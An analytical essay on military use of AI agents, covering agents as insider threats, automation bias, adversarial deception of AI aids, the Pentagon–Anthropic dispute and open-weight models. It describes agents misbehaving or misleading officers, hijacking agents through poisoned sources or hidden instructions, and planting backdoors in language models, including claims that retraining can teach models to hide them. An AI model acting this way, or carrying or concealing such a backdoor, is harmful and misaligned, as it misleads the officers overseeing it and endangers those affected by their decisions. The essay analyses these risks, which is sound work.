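Graves supports her argument with four cases from the history of intelligence. Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence, used his legitimate access for more than two decades to betray American operations and sources to Moscow. Routine monitoring did not catch him, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying inside the CIA and living far beyond his visible means. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that officials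 had missed, mishandled or explained away the warning signs.

Graves concludes from both men that a trusted insider who understands the checks can shape what the checkers see. She thinks a model could mislead an agency in the same way if the agency judged it only on its answers and written reasoning, since the model produces both.

The way the two men were caught is less encouraging for her approach. Investigators caught Hanssen through a source with knowledge of the other side, and Ames through source reporting, a financial investigation and an inquiry across several agencies. An AI agent that goes wrong without outside help has no handler for a defector to expose and no bank account to examine. In the Ames case, officials also had evidence and did not act on it, a problem that better tools for inspecting agents would not fix.

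Graves's closest parallel is Kim Philby, a senior officer in Britain's MI6 who spied for the Soviet Union for decades. Philby headed the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later served in Washington as MI6's chief liaison with the American services, so he could see what both countries suspected and which sources they relied on. Graves uses him to show how dangerous an insider becomes at the point where information turns into judgement. But Philby was working for Moscow and could choose what to distort and when. There is no reason to expect an agent's accidental bias to favour the enemy, although an enemy who discovered the bias could exploit it.

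Her last case, Israel's failure to anticipate the Yom Kippur War, involved no traitor. Before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Israel had reports of their preparations, but its intelligence officers assumed that Egypt would wait until it could control the air and that Syria would not go to war alone. This assumption, known as the "conceptzia", made the contrary evidence look less important than it was, and the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, treated it as central to the failure. Graves fears that an agent could similarly frame the evidence before an analyst begins to think about it.

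Of the four cases, this one fits an agent without motives best, but it fits the idea of an insider worst. Nobody in Israeli intelligence had to betray anything for the warning to fail, so vetting every analyst for disloyalty would not have helped. If bad framing is the main danger, an armed force may gain more from an officer who reads the raw reports and argues the opposite case than from a security clearance for the agent.

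### The gap in insider-threat rules

Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider-threat rules define an insider as a person or as personnel. They cite a Department of Defense instruction from 2014. Its replacement, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), also limits the term to people, defining an insider as "any person who has, or once had, authorized access" to the department's information, networks or other resources.

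Existing insider-threat programmes also look for human problems. Obama's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) required agencies to be able to monitor "employee use of classified networks". *Full Operating Capability*, a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calls the work "a human-centric endeavor" and aims to get employees help before a crisis. The Marine Corps offers its staff bulletins on moral outrage, burnout, financial risk and humiliation. The Pentagon's instruction provides for insider-threat offices to receive personnel, payroll and disciplinary files, but an agent has no such files.

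When these programmes deal with AI, they mostly treat it as something people use. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told a webinar that his agency uses AI to identify human insiders earlier, according to MeriTalk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, added material on AI when it revised its insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that this material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive, and SecureWorld points out that the guide leaves out the risk from AI systems themselves. Some of the security executives SecureWorld quoted want insider programmes to include agents, though their companies sell products for managing access.

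SecureWorld also reports that CISA's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. Insider-threat rules can handle a case like that because a person with authorised access put the documents at risk. If an agent had chosen to upload the same documents, an insider-threat office would have had no obvious subject to investigate.

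The gap is real but narrower than the definitions suggest. The rules still cover a soldier who builds a careless agent, because the soldier is a person with access who may cause harm unwittingly. The Pentagon's instruction also requires monitoring of user activity on classified systems. If an agent works under an officer's login, that monitoring may record what the agent does, but investigators could mistake this for the officer's own conduct and start looking into personal matters such as the officer's debts. Cyber security rules also apply to the agent, as software. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the gap may make AI models a greater risk than people. They do not show this, because they do not compare how well the controls on software work with how well the programmes for people work.

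### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Human insiders act for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. An agent has none of these motives, as Graves accepts, and Martin and Mercer note that AI systems do not bring grievances against their managers. Defenders of the insider view can reply that the official definition does not require a motive and that a leaked war plan does the same damage whoever leaked it.

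That reply justifies calling an agent an insider, but not using the same methods on it as on people. In a programme for people, debts and resentments suggest whom to watch, a supervisor's help may stop someone from becoming a threat, and the prospect of prison deters others. None of this has an obvious equivalent for an agent. Martin and Mercer propose deterring the outsiders who might manipulate an agent, but that would not stop an agent that misbehaves without being manipulated. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* urges security teams to treat agents as open to "defection or recruitment by adversaries". But one hidden instruction may be enough to recruit an AI agent, while a foreign intelligence service may have to cultivate a person for years.

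Pistillo and colleagues' phrase "functionally indistinguishable" is defensible if it means only that an agent and a person with the same access can cause some of the same harms. But their conclusion that AI models "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel" goes further, and it is wrong in ways that matter for security. A person can carry a document out of the building and can go to prison for it, while an agent can search thousands of files in the time a person needs to read one but reaches only what its software lets it reach. The memo's own recommendations depend on such differences. It calls for adversarial testing of models in the settings where they will work, and testers can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times with no memory of earlier trials, which they could not do with an officer.

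This ability to test is the most hopeful difference. Graves notes that an agency can pause an agent, copy it, study its training data and test its behaviour at scale. Researchers can also translate part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language, which they cannot do with a human officer's thoughts. She concludes that an agency able to inspect an agent will find it hard to defend a decision not to, though she does not conclude that agents are safer than people. Martin and Mercer are less optimistic about detection. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in January 2025, they predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, because AI can take in more information and is better at spotting patterns. By October they had softened "would" to "might". Neither they nor Graves provides data comparing how often investigators catch the two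 kinds of insider.

Copying also creates a danger that personnel security has never faced. Suppose that each of 1,000 officers has an independent 1% chance of being a harmful insider. About ten probably are, and the other 990 may notice. Now suppose that 1,000 agents run on a single model that has a 1% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. The expected number of flawed agents is again ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all do. If all do, there is no unflawed agent to report the problem. Copying also makes repairs easier, since a developer who finds the flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them. Real agents have different instructions, tools and data, so a flaw in the shared model may cause trouble in some and never appear in others.

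It is therefore unclear what should hold the clearance. Pistillo and colleagues call the model the insider, but a model has no access until someone builds an agent around it and grants permissions. Investigators assess a person's character and approve that same person's access, whereas an agent shares its model with thousands of others and has permissions that a clerk may have set days ago. If the Pentagon vetted 100,000 agents one by one, as it vets people, it would mostly be re-examining the same few models. It could instead examine those models in depth and review each agent's instructions and access separately.

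## The view that the main weakness is people's reliance on machine judgement

An agent that has passed every test and has not been hijacked can still be wrong, and the outcome then depends on whether the officer using it notices. Several writers in US military journals think officers often won't, because war makes people more inclined to defer to a machine that seems certain. Most of these writers have decision-support systems in mind, so their argument also applies to much military AI that is not an agent.

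Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, makes this case in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He compares AI to the British tanks on the Somme in 1916 and the M16 rifles issued to US troops in Vietnam. In both cases, an army sent equipment into battle before its soldiers understood how it failed. Soldiers notice at once when a rifle jams, but they may miss a wrong AI recommendation because it can look exactly like a right one.

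### Three habits that grow under stress

Hay begins his explanation with heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to make quick judgements. People use them more when they are tired, frightened or overloaded, and accepting the machine's answer is a convenient one. He describes three habits that can follow.

Hay calls one of them passing the buck. People tend to trust a source that looks authoritative, and software that presents a guess as a precise figure looks more authoritative than a sergeant who says "probably". His example is Habsora ("the Gospel"), which the Israeli military has used to generate target lists quickly, with colour-coded statistical estimates of collateral damage. An officer with a minute to decide may treat a colour as permission. Commanders also have a career incentive to defer to the software. A commander who follows his own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless,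 while one who follows the system can say he used the most advanced tool available. This incentive affects even a commander who privately doubts the recommendation, so teaching him about bias would not remove it.

Some experimental evidence links shifting responsibility to making mistakes. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka describes students who performed simulated flight tasks with a computer aid they knew to be fallible. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. They said this after the session, however, so some may have been explaining away a poor performance.

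Hay calls the second habit accept-and-forget thinking, which is automation bias when decisions are made quickly. The officer assumes that the machine has already checked its answer and moves on to the next problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives two reasons for this behaviour. People make less effort when they share a task, and they seem to treat a computer as someone to share it with. A pilot who sees the computer contradict the gauges may also conclude that he has fallen behind events, rather than that the computer is wrong. An officer who has just come on shift in a busy headquarters is in much the same position.

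Mental dependency, the third habit, builds up over months as staff stop working problems out for themselves and lose the ability to do so. The loss becomes apparent under stress, for example when an enemy jams the network and the staff must plan without the machine. Hay bases this on preliminary studies of students and other civilians. He adds that people who use generative AI tend to produce more polished solutions that resemble one another, which could make a unit's plans easier for an enemy to predict.

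In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, describes flattery as another problem. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and Burke thinks this is especially dangerous for generals, whose subordinates already hesitate to contradict them. A general who treats the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion may only be hearing his own. Burke's evidence that senior leaders are more susceptible is thin. It includes early research from business which found that executives use AI more than junior staff do, but heavier use does not mean worse judgement.

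### Errors of omission and commission

Over-reliance on an automated aid produces two kinds of error. Skitka defines an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it.

Suppose a headquarters uses software that monitors several sensors and warns of approaching drones. The staff make an omission error if they miss a drone on the radar display because the software did not warn them about it. They make a commission error if the software reports a hostile drone and they fire at it, although the radio log shows a friendly helicopter in the same place.

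Hay uses "omission" a little differently, to describe leaders who receive no recommendation and have too much data to decide without one. Those leaders know they have a problem, unlike the staff who never saw the drone. A remedy that required officers to verify every recommendation could prevent the shot at the helicopter, but it would not help with the missed drone, where there was no recommendation to verify.

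### The NASA checklist study

Hay's main evidence for accept-and-forget thinking comes from experiments in a NASA flight simulator. Some crews had a paper checklist and others had an electronic one with automated cues about what to do. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklist made the mistake the cues suggested more often than crews with the paper one, and they talked to each other less before acting.

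Hay does not name the study, but his description fits *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which used a simulated engine shutdown to test how such checklists affect decisions. Aviation Today reports, apparently from the same work, that 75% of crews using checklists with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper checklists.

Hay worries about the silence as much as the error. Headquarters staff catch many mistakes because somebody objects, and they may object less if they assume a machine has settled the matter. The study is weaker evidence on this point. Crews may have talked less simply because the electronic checklist handled some tasks that had required talking, such as keeping track of completed items. To find out whether silence caused the wrong decisions, researchers would have to make some crews discuss each cue and see whether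 they did better.

A language model also differs from a checklist from 1992 because it can argue persuasively for a bad recommendation, but can also list the objections to it when an officer asks. Hay accepts that nobody knows how automation bias will appear in Army units in combat. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres that vary fatigue, tempo and how the software presents its advice (as confidence scores, ranked lists or colours).

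### Why a more reliable machine may get less scrutiny

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that making AI more accurate has a drawback, because AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, takes the argument from a book by John Zerilli and colleagues. Frequent failures keep users alert, but when a system seldom fails, users are reduced to watching a screen, so their attention wanders and their skills fade.

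If a headquarters receives 20 recommendations a day from a decision aid that errs once in ten, the user sees two errors on an average day and learns what they look like. If the aid errs only once in a thousand, an error appears once every 50 days on average, and an officer who uses it for 30 days has about a 55% chance of never seeing one.

How much harm this does depends on how quickly people check less as the aid becomes more reliable. To show the pattern, this table uses invented figures for the share of errors caught, and it includes an aid of middling quality.

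| How often the aid errs | Errors in 2,000 recommendations | Share the user catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| Once in 100 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Once in 1,000 | 2 | None | 2 |

On these numbers, the middling aid does the most harm because it is good enough that its user checks it less, but it still makes many mistakes. The best aid does the least harm even though nobody checks it. For the worst aid to match the best, the user would have to catch 99% of its errors, which would mean checking all 2,000 recommendations carefully. The paradox is therefore a reason to expect smaller gains from better machines than their error rates suggest, but only sometimes a reason to prefer a worse one. However, the table counts all errors as equally serious. A headquarters that has never seen its aid fail may give it more important work, and the best aid's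 two errors could then both be strikes on the wrong building.

Skitka's report contains slight evidence that suspicion helps. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made. The report's discussion gives the opposite result, but the correlations in its table are negative. The comparison included only 39 students, and the more careful ones may simply have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

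The argument so far assumes that users eventually find out which recommendations were wrong. Pfaff points out that this is realistic when a system identifies vehicles, since someone can check whether the object was a tank, but much less so when it proposes a plan or predicts what the enemy intends. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed by luck. A planning aid could therefore give poor advice for months without its user seeing a clear error, and the user could come to trust it as much as an aid that is right 999 times in 1,000.

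*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes judging how well the people, software and data together fit the conditions in which they have to work, as well as whether the model is accurate. Its measures are whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps staff form plausible explanations, and leads to better decisions over time through feedback. The feedback measure runs into the problem it is meant to solve, because a staff can tell whether its decisions are improving only if it knows which earlier ones were good, and Pfaff argues that the outcome may not reveal this.

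### How an enemy can use a staff's trust

Over-reliance on a machine aid is a security problem as well as a source of error, because an enemy can choose when to make the aid fail. By then, staff may have had months of good advice from it and stopped checking. An error rate measured in ordinary use does not reflect this risk, because nobody was trying to fool the aid when it was measured.

In Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, Army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas argue that commanders who want to deceive an enemy must now also deceive the AI that advises him. Sensors have made it hard to hide an army, so Askew and Salinas recommend controlling how the enemy interprets what he sees. At Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army. He put his weaker troops in the centre, where impatient Roman commanders would expect to break through,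 and surrounded the legions as they pushed forward. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies could not conceal almost two million troops in southern England. They used Patton's invented army and radio traffic from real and imaginary units to reinforce the Germans' belief that the main attack would come at Calais. German commanders held reserves there even after the landings began.

Deception of this kind needs no access to the enemy's software. The opening scenario in Pfaff's monograph shows how it might work, although Pfaff uses it to illustrate good teamwork between soldiers and a machine. A model detects that armoured vehicles in a valley are too spread out for defence and too irregularly arranged for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They set the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support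 either explanation, and it refines its analysis as evidence comes in.

Now suppose the enemy knows how this staff works. It deliberately spreads its vehicles out in an odd pattern, then sends the supply trucks and radio signals that the model will search for. Each discovery makes the staff more confident in the wrong explanation, even though every sensor report is accurate. An officer might still question why the evidence is turning up so conveniently, but that is less likely if the model's warnings have been right all year.

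The Romans at Cannae and the Germans at Normandy were fooled without AI, so these cases do not show that a staff with AI is easier to fool than one without it. AI might even have helped the Germans, for instance by detecting that some of the units on the radio consumed no fuel. But AI may allow one trick to fool more headquarters, since those that share a model also share its flaws. An enemy can also rehearse the trick on the commercial version of a model like those on GenAI.mil, though imperfectly, since he would not have the staff's own data or instructions.

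*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's armed forces already train for "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's systems and to swamp those systems with noise. Chinese leaders also drill their own teams to spot when their machines are wrong, so they evidently see reliance on machine judgement as a weakness on both sides.

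Attackers can also deceive the machine by corrupting the information it uses, as in the attacks that worry the Five Eyes agencies. In Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026), Capt. Scott Pleasants of the Army Reserve imagines a cyber specialist who asks an AI system how to repair a communications failure. Someone has manipulated the system's sources, so its answer is detailed and confident but subtly wrong. The attacker needs no access to the network because the specialist, who has it, follows the answer at once. The network collapses hours later.

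Comparing several sources is the usual defence against a false report, but it works only if the sources are independent. Amyn Jan and Mitzi Perdue, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagine officials watching an AI system confirm that an enemy has broken a ceasefire. Several streams of evidence agree, but all of them rest on fabricated material. Sources that seem to corroborate each other may all be repeating the same false claim.

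Officers who simply distrust their machines can be exploited too. Askew and Salinas also recommend flooding the enemy's AI with false signals until his staff stop believing it. A staff that had switched off its drone warnings after a week of false alarms would be as vulnerable as one that believed every warning.

### When the machine acts instead of advising

When a decision-support system recommends moving a battery of guns, an officer still has to give the order, and may notice while doing so that the road is closed. An agent with the right permissions sends the order itself, and the officer may learn of it only from a message that the battery has moved.

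A commission error no longer requires a person to follow bad advice, because the agent both makes the choice and carries it out. The officer can only fail to notice the agent's mistake, which is closer to an omission error. That failure is also harder to avoid than in the laboratory. Skitka's students could check the aid's instructions at a glance against accurate gauges on the same screen. The logistics officer who receives a finished fuel estimate would have to open the agent's log and then the vehicle reports to discover that one company's figures were three months old.

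The finished result also doesn't show how many choices went into it. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in preparing an estimate and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 are right is about 82% (0.99^20), so nearly one estimate in five contains at least one wrong choice. An officer who approves each step has 20 opportunities to find an error, while one who sees only the estimate has a single opportunity and less information. If agents have been writing the estimates for years, he may never have learned to prepare one himself.

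Even that opportunity can disappear when agents pass results to one another because, as Jan and Perdue argue, nobody pauses to ask whether alarming news is old or whether its sources are independent. Developers could program an agent to make these checks, but someone would have to think of them in advance.

### The cost of refusing good advice

Critics of this view reply that algorithm aversion is a danger too. According to Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, people generally choose their own judgement over a demonstrably superior algorithm. Seeing the algorithm make a mistake puts them off, possibly because they compare it with perfection instead of with their own record. In the law review article *Robophobia*, Woods catalogues many forms of this bias and argues that it does serious harm. In war, a crew that trusted its own eyes over a more accurate warning system would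 let more drones through.

Skitka's results support this reply up to a point. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it, even though the experimenters had deliberately made the aid fail at times. But the aid was right about 88% of the time, and the students also had gauges that were never wrong. They could have scored close to 100% by using both, but they did only about as well as they would have by always following the aid.

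An average like this is also less reassuring against an enemy, who will try to make the aid fail when failure would do the most harm. The case for relying on a machine is therefore strongest when the enemy has little influence over its data, such as a unit's own fuel records, and weaker when the enemy controls much of the data, such as information about enemy vehicles.

A second reply is that individual officers often do not decide how far to trust a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. Whoever sets staffing levels also determines how much of the machine's work people have time to check. Pfaff's monograph cites another report from the centre, which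 found that the fire support staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War.

Much Army writing nevertheless addresses the individual leader. Shackelford and Lilly (2026), in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, want commanders who understand their tools and challenge their assumptions, and Hay's immediate remedy is for leaders to apply the Army's existing leadership doctrine. Officers can do this only if their organisation gives them time, a separate source of information and permission to be slower than the machine. The organisation would also have to change the career incentive Hay describes. As long as commanders face an inquiry for wrongly overriding the system but not for wrongly following it, officers have a good reason to follow it. An armed force could start by investigating both kinds of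 mistake in the same way.

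## The view that agents should be given more authority and that delay is the greater danger

Several officers, officials and company executives want armed forces to give agents more military work soon, because checking a machine's work takes time that an enemy may not allow. Most of them accept that an agent can be hijacked, misbehave or mislead a tired officer. They think an armed force that waits for these problems to be solved will lose to one that does not.

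### The argument from tempo

Tempo is the pace at which a force decides and acts compared with its opponent. A staff bases its plans on its latest reports, but the situation keeps changing while it works. Suppose a brigade takes 48 hours to plan a strike on a supply depot, and the enemy moves its depots every 24. The depot will be gone before the strike, however careful the planning was. If the enemy can also plan its own operations in an hour, the brigade will keep reacting to moves the enemy has already completed.

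In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025), Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer contrast Western decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours with agents that propose options in seconds. Agents for intelligence, logistics and planning would test war plans against live data all night and give the staff a list of changes and new risks in the morning. They predict that moving first will be "overwhelmingly decisive" and a side that falls too far behind may never catch up. Tadross and Strohmeyer disclose that they are executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

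Two officers, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, wrote in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024) that agents could write the many orders that follow from a commander's decision, saving hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. They wanted planners to fix risks as they arose rather than wait for a perfect product. According to MeriTalk, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in October 2026 that defenders need AI because attackers will use it whatever the rules are.

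Officials now cite the use of AI in war as evidence for this view. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that the Maven Smart System and a data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. He credited them with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also wrote that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different steps, in which case the slower one limits the overall speed. Stanley gave no error rate, but a rate of 1% would mean about 130 mistaken targets. Maven is also mainly a decision-support system, so its record is better evidence for the value of faster advice than for giving agents authority.

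### The CSIS staff study

Most armed forces still divide a headquarters into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, much as Napoleon's did. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, examined three replacements:

- The Networked Staff keeps the sections but shrinks them and gives each its own agent. The agents exchange data, and people review the results.
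- The Relational Staff has several teams of agents, each of which produces a complete plan. A person, probably the commander, chooses between the plans.
- The Adaptive Staff has a small human team that directs planning agents. Other agents keep comparing the plan with supplies, readiness and enemy movements, and send back corrections.

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini access to more than 200 texts on military history, organisational theory and US and Chinese doctrine. They had the models develop the three designs, list each design's strengths and weaknesses, and judge how each would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of precision strikes and an amphibious landing. Groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops. The models also supplied the scores, which appear to be out of five.

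| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff scored highest overall, but the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The report's summary wrongly gives the Adaptive Staff the highest score in every scenario, and American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), a popular account of the study, repeats the error. The Adaptive Staff's published overall average also looks wrong, since its three scenario scores average 4.23 instead. The published averages for the other two designs match their scenario scores. Correcting the Adaptive Staff's average does not change the overall ranking.

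A bigger limitation is that language models rated written descriptions of staffs, and no real staff took part. Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between designs were statistically significant, but this shows only that three models consistently scored one description higher. More runs would not show whether the scores were right. The study also did not score a traditional staff or time any staff, so no measurements support its finding that small staffs produced options faster than "larger legacy organizations".

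Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and recommend years of wargames to test the designs. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and the researchers used a Scale AI product. The most useful part of the study may be its list of ways each design could fail. For example, the few people trained to choose between plans in a Relational Staff would become targets for assassination or blackmail. An enemy could feed false data into the Adaptive Staff's corrections until the staff's picture of the battle was wrong. A wargame could test both weaknesses and also give a traditional staff the same problem and deadline for comparison.

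### Agents as subordinates

Maj. Cody Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, wants armed forces to treat agents as subordinates. His argument depends on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, then leaving them to decide how. For example, a captain may be ordered to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross at dawn. If the bridge collapses and the radio fails, a captain who knows the order's purpose will look for another crossing instead of guarding the ruins. Mission command lets a force keep fighting when its commander is out of reach, provided the commander knows the subordinates well enough to predict what they will do.

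Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that an agent that can pursue a commander's purpose while cut off from that commander is more like a captain than a tool. He would place agents under named commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that their units control. Because nobody can punish an agent, he would make the human commander answer for everything the agents do, including orders that one agent gave another and no person wrote.

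Nichols prefers to qualify agents task by task because general ability is a poor guide to performance on a particular task. He cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He proposes that about six officers each command a unit of agents for a year, with a human staff of ten that includes a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. They would keep records of model versions, orders and human interventions.

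His practical evidence comes from a hobby project. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents in his basement to look for underpriced computer hardware, and he accepts that this experience does not apply to combat. The METR results also weaken his comparison with human subordinates, because an agent can master a long task and still fail a trivial one. A commander can assume that a captain who plans river crossings well can also read a map, but cannot safely make that kind of assumption about an agent. Mission command matters most when events depart from the plan, which is when an agent's record on past tasks is least informative.

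In practice, Nichols relies on less novel methods. He limits his agents' tools, keeps a way to shut them down and retests a model after changing it. The Five Eyes agencies would recognise most of this as least privilege and careful testing.

### The January 2026 strategy and Agent Network

The Department of War (2026) made speed its policy in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to get new models to the force within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The seven leading projects must report how quickly they deploy systems. Hegseth also ordered measures of usage and effect on missions,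 but did not ask for error rates.

The 30-day target fits badly with Nichols's plan. If a unit spends months qualifying an agent and then replaces its model, the old results may no longer apply. The unit would have to repeat the tests, keep the older model or trust the new one untested.

Hegseth described Agent Network, one of the seven projects, as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon launched the project on 25 June 2026, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Its agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*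 says they do not select or strike targets by themselves. As launched, Agent Network is therefore closer to decision support than Hegseth's description suggests. How much protection this limit provides depends partly on whether people can review the options as fast as the agents produce them.

### An agent that also answers to its maker

A human subordinate answers to one chain of command, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the company that trained its model. That company decides what the model will refuse, sets the terms of use and may supply updates or withdraw the service. Nichols objects that an agent cannot be commanded by both a unit and a vendor.

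This worry reached court in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

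The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A commander who builds a plan around an agent needs to know that it will not refuse halfway through. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battle management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is broader than the two exclusions Axios describes. The government also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

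Anthropic argues that the government punished it for publicly defending the limited conditions it had set on its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about domestic surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. In court, the company argued that the law on supply-chain risks requires malicious intent and that Hegseth never found any. It also says that the supply-chain risk designation leaves other US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

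Each side has won once, because the government made its two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for protected speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, explains that the majority did not require malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

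Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, based on its record in three earlier cases. In early December 2026, the designation was still in force and the court had published no decision on the request. Contractors may have to report where they use Claude in Pentagon work and stop if told to. Michael said the Pentagon itself was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had done so in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

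The dispute combines two dangers that need different remedies. A model might refuse a task, and the Pentagon can reduce that risk by choosing suppliers who accept its terms. Someone at the supplier, such as a spy, might also secretly alter the model, even if the company has agreed to every lawful use. The court's reasoning about training and updates applies to any company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon, whatever terms it has accepted.

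### Contracts or open weights

The Pentagon relies mainly on contracts. Hegseth's strategy requires "any lawful use" language in new AI contracts. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, proposes that they also require companies to protect their models against poisoning. Contracts give the armed forces access to the strongest models while the vendor keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, out of enemy hands. But a contract provides a remedy after something goes wrong, and a unit cannot learn from it what is in the model. If the model runs in a distant data centre, an enemy can cut the connection. Users can also lose access because of a dispute in Washington, as Claude's users did.

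The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A unit can run it on its own computers, test the exact version it will use, retrain it, and keep using it even if the developer objects. Nichols would send such models where the enemy might capture them, because the enemy could already download the original and would gain more from capturing a closed model.

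Because the model is public, an enemy can also practise hijacking it in private for as long as he likes. Nichols acknowledges that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and he runs one from Alibaba. He also removes refusals that interfere with his missions. Removing them can change the model's other behaviour, so a unit that copied him would take on testing that a vendor might otherwise do.

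Backdoors threaten both kinds of model. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 13 billion parameters. In 2025, one researcher planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by altering public code that DeepSeek later used for training. Nichols hopes that units with access to the weights can find hidden triggers by examining the model's internal activity, then retrain the model. Mahmood is more pessimistic, reporting that backdoors are nearly impossible to detect and that retraining sometimes teaches a model to conceal them. Testers who have the weights can examine more of the model, but they may still miss a backdoor.

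### When speed helps

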